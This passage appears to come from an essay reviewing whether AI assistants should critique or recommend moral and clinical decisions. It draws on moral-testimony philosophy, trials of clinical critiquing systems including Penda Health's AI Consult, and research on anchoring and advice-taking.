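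Many of Lara and Deckers's sample questions are blunt, such as "Is this your last reason?" and "What about this other reason?" An assistant might similarly ask the doctor whether by "trust" she means that the patient likes her or that he tells her the truth. It might then ask why she believes what he says about his seizures if he is hiding his driving from the licensing authority. That last question seems more useful than most of the rules a designer could write down, because it starts from her own reason for staying silent and gives her grounds to doubt it.

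Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, develops the idea further as SocrAI. He adds virtual reality so that users can see a situation from someone else's position. He also admits that many people will not enjoy having their beliefs challenged, and that the willing users will be those who already think an examined life is worth the effort. There may be few such users in a busy clinic.

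All these designs assume that the problem lies in how one person reasons. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, argue that this assumption fails for the most divisive questions, where people hold coherent but incompatible values. In their prototype, CONSIDER, a language model presents the user with a serious opposing view to clarify what she values rather than move her towards the middle. Medical reporting is far less divisive than abortion, but the point still applies in part. The American epilepsy organisations could defend leaving the choice to clinicians, and a regulator could defend a mandatory duty to report, without either making a mistake of fact or logic. A critic that searches the doctor's reasoning for errors might find none, yet she would still benefit from hearing the strongest case for the other side.

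### The argument against deferring

The usual argument for critique is that moral decisions should rest on reasons the person understands, so it is not enough for the doctor to get the right answer. A critique gives her those reasons, whereas deferring to an adviser gives her only a verdict. The argument comes from a philosophical debate about moral testimony, which means taking someone's word on a moral question.

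Sarah McGrath set out the puzzle in "The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference" (2009). It seems fine to rely on a mechanic about brakes, but odd to believe that eating meat is wrong purely because a reliable person said so. If some people know more about morality than others, as some do about brakes, it isn't obvious why deferring to them should be worse than deferring to a mechanic.

*Rage Against the Authority Machines*, by Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, collects several objections to deferring to others on moral questions. Alison Hills argues that testimony can pass on knowledge but not understanding. Someone who knows only *that* stealing from a friend is wrong won't know how to judge a case that looks different, and can't justify herself to others. Robert Howell and Roger Crisp argue that deferring gets in the way of developing virtue or practical wisdom. Iskra Fileva argues that it is unfair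 to others, because a community works out its morality together and a person who never uses her own judgement free rides on those who do.

These are good reasons to want the doctor to understand her decision. Another is that the GMC expects her to explain and justify what she did, and she can't do that by citing a verdict whose grounds she doesn't know.

She may still sometimes be right to act on a verdict she doesn't fully grasp. Paulina Sliwa, in "In Defense of Moral Testimony" (2012), argues that people ask for moral advice all the time and are often right to follow it, for instance when they have reason to distrust their own judgement, as a doctor who has grown fond of a patient does. David Enoch's "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014) focuses on the people who bear the risk. If deferring makes her less likely to wrong somebody, insisting on her own judgement gambles with that person's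 interests. The other road users have not agreed to bear that risk so that she can develop practical wisdom.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Landes and colleagues say they are asking whether people become better moral agents, not whether they do the right thing. That is the right question for a medical student working through old cases. But for a doctor whose patient is about to drive home, other people's safety probably has to come first, and understanding the decision is one consideration among several.

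The claim that deference supplies only a verdict is true of a bare instruction such as "report him", but not of recommendation mode in general. In the doctor's case, the recommending assistant mentioned the recent seizure and the danger to other people, and the doctor could have thought about both. Landes and colleagues direct much of their criticism at systems that give advice without explaining it. METHAD's designers can read the meaning of every node and connection, but a doctor who sees only its output of 0.7 can't tell what reasons led to it.

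The argument is stronger because current language models are inconsistent. According to *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, a model given the same dilemma twice can reach different judgements for different reasons. A doctor who simply defers to the model may therefore be acting on whichever answer she happened to get. But an objection can be useful even when its source is unreliable. Landes and colleagues describe two co-workers with a running joke in which each tells the other that the statistics in her new paper are wrong. One day the joke prompts one of them to think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. She didn't need to believe the joke, because she could check the work herself. If a model tells a doctor that she may have forgotten to ask about the patient's commute, she can check that too, even if the model is often wrong.

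But critique does not guarantee understanding either. The doctor can defer to a critic as easily as to an adviser, by changing whatever it objects to until the objections stop. If it says that her note doesn't mention road users, she can add a sentence about them and think no more about it. Landes and colleagues distinguish "authority machines", whose advice users take at face value, from "inspiration machines", which help users make up their own minds. They favour the Socratic assistant as the best existing design for the second purpose, but warn that wording alone doesn't separate the two. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is phrased as a question but implies a verdict. A flat assertion can also set a user thinking if she treats it as something to argue with. The difference depends on the user's attitude, so the system has to earn enough respect that she considers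 its comments, but not so much that she simply obeys them.

So the argument establishes less than its supporters want. It supports using systems that give reasons and leave the person some work to do. A critic that waits until they have decided does this, and a system that recommends a decision and explains its reasons may do so too. Experiments are needed to find out how people respond to each.

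### Neutrality, candour and paternalism

Lara claims that his assistant would be neutral about substantive values and enforce only procedural standards such as sound logic, clear concepts and respect for evidence. One objection is that a critic without values can't improve anyone. Lara replies that these standards already rule out many positions, and that more than one of the remaining ones may be acceptable.

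Critics doubt that the proposal is as neutral as it sounds. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, notice that the check for "ethical plausibility" in Lara and Deckers's design hints at substantive moral content, although Lara and Deckers present it as neutral. Lara also says that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal point of view that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests, and he treats this as a formal requirement of morality. But many doctors believe that they owe their own patients more than they owe strangers. The doctor in the epilepsy case may be one of them, and an assistant that demanded impartiality from her would be taking sides. The virtual reality scenes raise the same difficulty, since someone has to choose whether she sees the road from the patient's seat or the cyclist's.

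A designer can't remove this problem but can make it visible. The critic could label each comment as a factual correction, a GMC requirement, a conflict with something the doctor said, or a moral judgement that others reject. The doctor could then dismiss a comment for the right reason. Labels would do little to reveal what the critic leaves out, so someone also needs to check for omissions. O'Neill and colleagues regard outside influence on such assistants as inescapable, which seems a safer starting point than promising neutrality.

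An open recommendation may also be more honest than differential critiquing, which hides the system's preferred plan. Lara would also let a critic keep quiet about errors. He sees no problem if SocrAI learned that the best way to make a user more precise was to follow his arguments through to the end instead of pointing out his errors. Teachers do this, and a student who has signed up for it has little to complain about. But a doctor who asks for help with a live case has a stronger claim to know what the system has found, so it should tell her about any error. It should also tell her its preferred plan once she has made her decision, though from then on it would be recommending as well as critiquing.

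Another objection is that the user didn't ask for a critique. Someone who uses an assistant to draft a letter may resent its views on whether she should send it. Lara discusses paternalism in connection with nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the others. He objects to nudges that exploit mental shortcuts to push people towards a designer's values, but accepts those that prompt people to reflect. By this standard, a critique that includes its reasons is acceptable, at least when the user can ignore it. Monitoring a user's sleep and hormone levels, which Lara and Deckers also propose, is much more intrusive.

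Strictly speaking, paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good. The doctor's critic would speak up mainly for other people's good, and the medical profession already requires her to take such criticism from colleagues. The complaint of paternalism is much stronger when a man has decided not to visit his estranged father and asks only for help with train times. He may have thought about the decision for years, and the assistant knows almost nothing about it.

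Anthropic and OpenAI, which make leading assistants, have published rules that lean towards restraint in moral criticism. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists lecturing or moralising when no one asked among the failings of an over-cautious assistant. By default, Claude should not volunteer its own opinions on hot-button issues, although it should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that an assistant should give a fair account of the significant views on contested questions. They also say that it should avoid flattery and, when users ask for a critique of their ideas, act as a firm sounding board rather than just praise them.

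Under rules like these, a general-purpose assistant would probably criticise the doctor's silence if she asked it to, but would be more hesitant if she only asked it to tidy her notes. A hospital that wanted objections in both cases would have to write that into its own instructions and decide which of the six standards to enforce.

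## What clinical trials of critiquing systems found

When Miller proposed critiquing in 1983, he hoped clinicians would find it more useful than instructions, but he had no trial evidence for this. A fair test would use the same program and cases throughout and vary only whether the program did the work or commented on a person's work. An experiment with blood-bank technologists came close to this design.

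### One task, two roles for the computer

Blood-bank technologists have to work out which antibodies a patient carries, because some would attack transfused blood. They mix the patient's serum with test cells whose surface markers they know, see which mixtures react, and use the pattern to rule out antibodies one at a time. If they rule out even one by mistake, they can miss an antibody that would attack the transfused blood.

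Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, compared two roles for a computer in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. In one role, the computer completed subtasks whenever a technologist asked. In the other, the technologists did the analysis themselves while the computer monitored and critiqued it. A critic of this kind might object, for example, when someone rules out an antibody that the reactions still allow. The version that completed subtasks led to 29% more errors than the version that critiqued. (The journal posted the paper online in 2020, but the technology is that of the 1990s, when the same team was developing its critic AIDA, the Antibody Identification Assistant.)

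The 29% is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how common errors were. It could mean a rise from 2% to 2.6% of cases or from 40% to 52%. With only 32 people, the true difference could also be much smaller or larger.

"Brittleness" in the title refers to a program that works well on the cases its designers foresaw and fails on others. Irandoust presents critics as an answer to this problem in principle. A technologist who has worked through the exclusions has some chance of noticing when the program is wrong, while one who asked the computer to do them sees only the result. That may well explain the gap. But only the critiquing version checked the technologists' own work for slips, so its group may have done better because the program caught their mistakes, and not because automation made the other group careless.

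The automated functions completed subtasks but did not recommend a decision, so the technologists who used them still had to name the antibody. In the epilepsy case, the nearest equivalent would be an assistant that worked out the patient's seizure risk on request and left the doctor to decide about reporting. The pilot suggests that people should do the intermediate reasoning themselves, but it did not directly compare critique with a full recommendation.

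A larger claim for AIDA rests on a comparison with unaided technologists. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave four cases to two groups of technologists, one using the critic and one with no support. The group using the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases (*p* < 0.000005), a difference that would almost never arise by chance if the critic had no effect. This suggests that a critic can be much better than no support when a task has a definite answer.

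### Comments on other doctors' patients

HyperCritic, a Dutch program for reviewing the treatment of high blood pressure, read general practitioners' electronic records and commented on what it found, without asking doctors to enter their plans. *Comparison of computer-aided and human review of general practitioners' management of hypertension* (van der Lei, Musen and colleagues, 1991) reports a study in which the program and eight physicians independently reviewed the records of 20 patients, covering 243 visits. The reviews produced 468 comments. At least six of the eight physicians judged 260 of them correct, and HyperCritic had made 118 of those.

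The program missed the other 142 mainly because the record lacked the necessary data, its knowledge had gaps, or doctors had not reached enough of a consensus for the program to apply. Better records and a better program could fix the first two problems, but not the lack of consensus.

Van der Lei and colleagues also scored each reviewer with an "index of merit", which is sensitivity (the share of correct comments that the reviewer made) plus specificity (the share of incorrect comments that the reviewer avoided) minus 1. HyperCritic scored 0.62 and the physicians scored between 0.3 and 0.56. But HyperCritic made only 118 of the 260 correct comments, a sensitivity of 0.45, so its index across all comments could not exceed 0.45. The 0.62 must therefore apply only to the limited set of problems that HyperCritic was built to detect.

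A separate panel of 14 general practitioners then rated 65% of HyperCritic's comments on these visits as relevant or somewhat relevant and 16% as erroneous or possibly erroneous. The human reviewers' comments did about as well, at 61 to 68% and 15 to 18% respectively.

Individual ratings varied widely around the averages. One member of the panel judged none of HyperCritic's comments relevant, while another judged 82% of them relevant, even though all the members were doctors in the same country looking at a condition that they measure with a number. A critiquing system with a respectable average rating may still be useless to some of the people who have to work with it, and its designers won't find this out unless they look at individual users.

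None of this shows whether doctors change what they do. A randomised trial in 32 practices with 40 general practitioners tested that using AsthmaCritic, a program that applied Dutch guidelines on asthma and chronic lung disease in a similar way. Doctors in both groups had the guidelines on paper, so the trial isolated the effect of having a program apply them to individual patients. Doctors who used the program measured lung function more often and entered more of the measurements in coded form. They also had more contacts with patients aged 12 to 39 and wrote them fewer prescriptions for cromoglycate, a preventive asthma drug. Overall, the program changed how doctors monitored patients more than how they treated them.

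The researchers counted measurements and prescriptions but did not count asthma attacks. Because the critiquing system reads the medical record, doctors also had a reason to keep fuller records, so some of the apparent change in care may only reflect better record-keeping. The same doubt applies to the much larger studies of AI Consult.

### A critic that runs during the visit

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then treat almost every kind of condition, often without a specialist to ask. Penda first tried fixed reminders for some common illnesses. Together with other efforts to improve care, the reminders raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but they covered too few conditions.

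In February 2024 Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult, a large language model tool that commented when a clinician pressed a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda's reviewers rated 85 of 100 responses as good or outstanding and none as unsafe, but clinicians often did not act on correct advice.

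In the second version, from January 2025, the record system automatically sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time a clinician leaves an important field. These fields are the main complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis and medications. The prompt contains Kenyan guidelines, information about Penda's clinics, and examples of when to give each response. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

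Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a critical concern, which the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave everything as it was.

Penda first planned to call the model only when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and it was awkward to take them back in front of the patient, so even correct advice came too late to be useful. Penda therefore moved the review to the end of each field.

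That solved only part of the problem. Responses slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once, and engineers had to rework the code to bring the average response time under three seconds. Some clinicians also tended to write up visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to type during the consultation.

A comment can also come too early. In testing, the system treated acknowledging a red alert as leaving the field the clinician was now typing in. It then reviewed the half-written notes, found them incomplete and raised another red alert, which the clinician had to acknowledge, and so on.

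The original design showed nothing when the model had no objection, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Adding a green tick let them carry on, but it also made the lack of an objection look like approval.

AI Consult's alerts recommend actions as well as criticising decisions. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives an example in which a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis but left out the anaemia shown by a blood test. AI Consult flagged the omission and recommended looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency or chronic disease, considering iron studies, and including the anaemia in the plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis but did not change the list of investigations, apparently adopting one of the suggested causes without the suggested test. That may have been sensible in a clinic with few resources,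 but it also shows how easily users can adopt a critic's hint as their answer.

The order of the fields further mixes critique with recommendation. The system comments on the clinical notes before the clinician has entered a diagnosis, so a critique of the notes that mentions a likely illness is also a recommendation for the diagnosis.

### Fewer errors on paper

Korom and colleagues studied the second version between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given it to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the rest, it ran in "shadow mode", reviewing the notes without showing anyone its response. The researchers report 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579, apparently because someone swapped two digits.

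A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main study period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer errors in ordering investigations. These are relative reductions. Treatment errors occurred in roughly 49% of visits instead of 57%, or one fewer visit with an error for every 14.

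When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (Fleiss' κ between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). An "error" here is therefore the opinion of one or two physicians reading a record. Random disagreement between raters makes a real effect harder to detect, so it doesn't explain the result.

The model reviewed both groups' notes, so the researchers could also check whether its colours corresponded to actual errors. The table gives the share of visits in which physicians found an error, by the colour of the model's last response.

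| Part of the visit | Last response red | Last response yellow | Last response green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not for investigations. Physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick, the best result, so a clinician who stops thinking after seeing green will miss many errors.

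The improvement on paper did not clearly show up in patients' outcomes. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure, since those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medication (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had got the medication they wanted.

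In two cases where the patient died, the model generated warnings that the clinician did not see or may not have seen. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse saw a clinician without the tool, and the model generated several red alerts in shadow mode, where nobody could see them. An infant with fever and low oxygen saw a clinician who had the tool. The model recommended oxygen and a new assessment of the child's breathing, but red alerts did not appear reliably that early in the rollout, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

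OpenAI paid for this study, and its employees helped analyse and write it. That is a reason to give more weight to the later randomised trial, for which OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients who came in between April and July 2025. The researchers counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Six Kenyan family physicians who did not know which officers had used the tool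 decided which events qualified.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, however, the odds of failure were about 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This difference was not statistically significant.

Patients whose officers had the tool had more treatment failures but a lower adjusted risk, most likely because the two groups of officers worked in different places. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the patients in the analysis saw an officer with AI Consult and 24 saw one without. At Pipeline, 90 saw an officer with it and 585 saw one without. If officers with the tool happened to see more of their patients at clinics where treatment often fails, the unadjusted totals would make the tool look worse because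 of where it was used.

An invented example shows how the direction can flip:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, but total failures are higher with the tool because most patients in the tool group went to the clinic with the worse record. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjustment compares results within each clinic and also keeps a few clinical officers with unusually many failures from dominating the result.

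Agweyu and colleagues' estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But their model pulls the clinics' estimates towards each other, so these are not 14 independent confirmations. The adjusted figure is the better guide because it was the planned analysis and accounts for the imbalance. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That description omits the fact that the tool's group had eight more failures.

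The trial was too small to detect the effect being tested. The researchers had planned to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for a pop-up. They estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

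The written record improved here too. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult. The odds ratios were similar for the completeness of the notes (1.68) and the treatment plan (1.71). However, officers could copy parts of the system's suggestions into their notes, so GPT-4o may have written some of the better text. The researchers also checked what officers did for specific conditions and found little sign of improvement. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and used antibiotics correctly about equally often. They were no better at diagnosing high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in children.

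A critiquing system can still matter a great deal to one patient. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert recommended a heart check because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She also said that about half the recommendations are not particularly helpful, but few are wrong. The system costs four US cents per patient, so it may be good value anyway.

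### Alerts that people ignore

When a critiquing system interrupts too often, people stop reading its responses, a problem known as alert fatigue. The Penda studies describe it in unusual detail. Over the 2025 study, AI Consult produced about 155,000 responses for its users, or seven to eight per visit, counting the green ticks. At the start, in 45% of their visits, the model gave a red response the first time it reviewed some part of the notes. Clinicians are unlikely to see such a frequent warning as an emergency.

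Penda tuned the alert thresholds by rewriting the prompt. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert, because a clinician can't assess a patient properly without them. Missing details of the patient's history had also triggered red alerts. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change their note-taking more than Penda thought realistic, so it chose a more lenient threshold. The threshold for a serious omission therefore reflects what busy clinicians will put up with as well as what is medically important.

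Better thresholds did not make clinicians respond to the alerts. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left 35 to 40% of visits with an unresolved red response, about the same as colleagues who could not see them. Penda then told each clinician what share of visits they left in red and how they ranked against their peers, appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, and offered weekly coaching. The share fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among those who could not see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% before this campaign, indistinguishable from zero, and 13% afterwards.

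Irandoust passes on the suggestion that people may tolerate criticism from a computer better than from a colleague because it stays between them and the machine. The campaign at Penda meant that AI Consult's criticism was no longer private. A clinician who knows that managers count unresolved red alerts can improve the count either by improving the care or by editing the notes until the colour changes.

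Korom and colleagues interpret another trend as learning. The share of visits with a red first response fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used the tool and hardly changed among the rest. Clinicians may have learned from the feedback and begun to avoid the mistakes, as several of them said. They may also have learned to write notes that the model would rate well. Both probably happened. The researchers raise a similar concern about using language models to judge the clinicians' work, because the clinicians had already been getting feedback from one such model. The language models' ratings showed larger benefits than the physicians' ratings did.

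Some clinicians had good reasons to ignore an alert. One complained that the tool marked injections red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others wrote that it kept changing its approach or recommended drugs that local clinics don't stock. An alert that ignores a reason the user has already given is worse than a merely unnecessary one, because it suggests that giving reasons is pointless.

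In the randomised trial, experts examined 1,000 responses with red alerts and the officers' reactions. They rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of cases.

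By that standard, the main problem was that officers relied on the alerts too little. If they had followed every red alert, they would have acted on bad advice about one time in 24. Using their own discretion, they made a choice the experts disapproved of in nearly three cases out of four. Outright refusal explains only part of this, because even if every full acceptance and every refusal had been unjustified, at least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved partial compliance. Perhaps officers did the easy half of what an alert suggested and skipped the half that took time or cost the patient money. The experts judged the decisions afterwards from the record, with no patients waiting.

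### From medicines to moral decisions

The findings about timing should apply almost unchanged to the doctor with the epileptic patient. Penda's clinicians found it hard to take back a plan they had explained to a patient, which supports commenting before the doctor promises her patient silence. They also didn't use the first version's button in many ordinary consultations, which counts against waiting for the doctor to ask.

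The reductions in error apply only to the parts of her decision that someone can check. A critic would probably catch a missing warning to the patient or a miscounted seizure-free period, just as AI Consult caught missing vital signs. The physicians who rated Penda's records agreed only modestly, which suggests that error ratings for the rest of her decision would be unstable. Even when the subject was only blood pressure, the 14 Dutch doctors ranged from finding none of the same critic's comments relevant to finding 82% relevant.

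Her notes would very likely improve, which has some value in itself because the GMC expects her to record her advice and be able to justify what she did. But AsthmaCritic and AI Consult both changed records more clearly than they changed treatment or health. A paragraph in her notes about other road users would be weak evidence that she had thought about them, especially if the critic had supplied the wording.

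Ranking clinicians by their unresolved alerts made AI Consult effective, but it is the method a hospital should be most reluctant to copy for moral objections. The ranking makes sense when an alert concerns a pulse that nobody took. Ranking doctors by unresolved moral objections would reward those who gave in to the critic and embarrass those who had considered the objection and rejected it for good reasons. A hospital could instead require a doctor to answer a serious objection in a sentence or two, and have a colleague read some of the answers.

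## How seeing a recommendation first changes a judgement

An early alert from AI Consult can suggest a diagnosis that the clinician might not have reached alone. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the influence of a value or answer seen early on a person's later judgement. Anchoring is one of the main arguments for making people decide before they see the AI's response.

### A number from a wheel

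*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an anchoring experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

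The two anchors were 55 points apart and the two estimates were 20 points apart, so about 36% of the difference between the arbitrary anchors carried over into the estimates.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the numbers in descending order and 512 among those who saw them in ascending order. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upwards by far too little.

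The anchoring study closest to a moral decision concerns prison sentences. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report that trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average considered a rape case and a prosecutor's demand for either 34 or 12 months. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, again over a third of the gap between the demands. They knew the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Law students were influenced about as much as the judges, so experience gave little protection. In other experiments that Mussweiler and colleagues review, warning people about the distortion and telling them its direction didn't help either.

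Anchoring seems to occur even when a question has no known answer, since no later measurement could show which sentence the judges should have given. But the judges had to produce a number, whereas the doctor has to choose between reporting the epileptic patient and staying silent.

### Two explanations, both in trouble

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems acceptable. Someone who doesn't know the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, where water freezes, remember that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature, and guess only a few degrees lower.

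This explanation does not account well for plausible anchors. If 34 months already seems an acceptable sentence, the judge has no reason to start adjusting. The explanation also implies that people with less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it.

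The second explanation, selective accessibility, comes from Strack and Mussweiler's *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* (1997). To decide whether an anchor might be right, a person looks for facts that would fit it, and those facts then come to mind more easily when they make their own judgement. A judge who wonders whether 34 months is appropriate will think of what makes the crime serious. As evidence, Mussweiler and colleagues note that a question about the height of the Brandenburg Gate influences estimates of its height more than estimates of its width. If the effect came from the number alone, both estimates should shift equally.

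In a 2019 paper cited by Röseler and colleagues, Harris and colleagues reported failures to replicate one of this account's key results.

If the selective accessibility explanation is right, the sentence "you should tell the DVLA" can act as an anchor even though it contains no number. It would lead the doctor to think first of crashes and bereaved families, which could make her give less weight to her patient's trust. Adding reasons to the recommendation might strengthen this effect, because it would give her one-sided evidence instead of leaving her to think of it. But anchoring disappeared in two of Röseler and colleagues' studies, which replaced the usual typed estimate with a visual scale or a choice between two options, so the effect found with a wheel of fortune may not carry over in full to a choice between reporting a patient and staying silent.

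### Measuring how far advice moves people

Anchoring experiments usually start with people who have not yet formed a view. The judge-advisor experiment starts with people who have. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* credits this framework to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. One participant, the "judge", makes a first estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. The advisor may be another person, a group or an algorithm. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first judgement to the advice that the judge moves:

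weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose the doctor rates how permissible it would be to report her patient against his wishes, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (completely). She first answers 3, the assistant recommends 7, and she settles on 4.2. The weight is (4.2 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 1.2 / 4 = 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 3 and 1 if she had moved to 7.

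A negative weight means that the person moved away from the advice. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), weights outside the range from 0 to 1 are rare, perhaps less than 5%. Researchers often round them to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, which is harmless for guesses about distances between cities. For moral advice, rounding could hide an important effect. A doctor who feels lectured may become more determined to stay silent, but rounding her negative weight to 0 would make it look as though she had merely ignored the advice.

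People usually move less than halfway toward the advice they receive. Bonaccio and Dalal's 2006 review put the typical weight of advice at 0.2 to 0.3. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a weight of 0.39. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true figure may be lower. The weight depended on how the advisor was described. It was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice.

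*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains, citing Soll and Larrick, that an average can mislead. If ten doctors each start at 3, see a recommendation of 7 and move to 4.2, the average weight they give the recommendation is 0.3. The average is also 0.3 if seven of them ignore the recommendation and three adopt it completely. A hospital would have quite different concerns in the two cases.

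Researchers often treat 0.5 as the rational weight, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates tends to cancel out their errors. This makes sense for estimates of the distance between two cities, but it is much harder to defend when one person thinks that reporting is barely permissible and another thinks it is mostly fine. A compromise rating of 5 may be a view that neither can give reasons for.

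One finding suggests that people may rely on advice more when there is no known correct answer. When participants knew nothing about the advisor's quality, Bailey and colleagues found that they gave advice a weight of 0.55 for subjective or uncertain estimates and 0.35 for objective ones. But the first group included tasks such as forecasting share prices and rating services. People may not care much about a share price they are unsure of, whereas a doctor may feel strongly about whether to report even while unsure. Bailey and colleagues also excluded decisions between qualitatively different options, such as the doctor's.

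### Why people discount advice

Egocentric discounting is the tendency to give one's own estimate more weight than an advisor's. An influential explanation by Yaniv and Kleinberger is that people can inspect their own reasons but not the advisor's. The doctor remembers how frightened her patient looked when she mentioned the DVLA, but she sees only a "7" from the assistant, with no reasons. They also suggest that, when judging an advisor's reputation, people give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the chance of good advice, so they treat average advisors much like bad ones.

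Anchoring may contribute too. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes the idea that people stay too close to their own first estimate, much as Tversky and Kahneman's students stayed too close to the result of their first few multiplications. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting advice to confidence in the first decision combined with little trust in the advice.

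Better information about who is more accurate doesn't stop people from relying too much on their own judgement. In the experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), participants got feedback after every trial, and in one experiment the researchers told them how their accuracy compared with the adviser's. They still trusted their own judgement more than the record justified, and missed an average of 13% of the accuracy gains available to them.

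If Yaniv and Kleinberger are right, a critique has an advantage over a bare recommendation because it consists mostly of reasons. The doctor can examine the objection that she hasn't considered other road users, but a bare recommendation of 7 gives her no reasons to examine. A recommendation with a good explanation has the same advantage as a critique.

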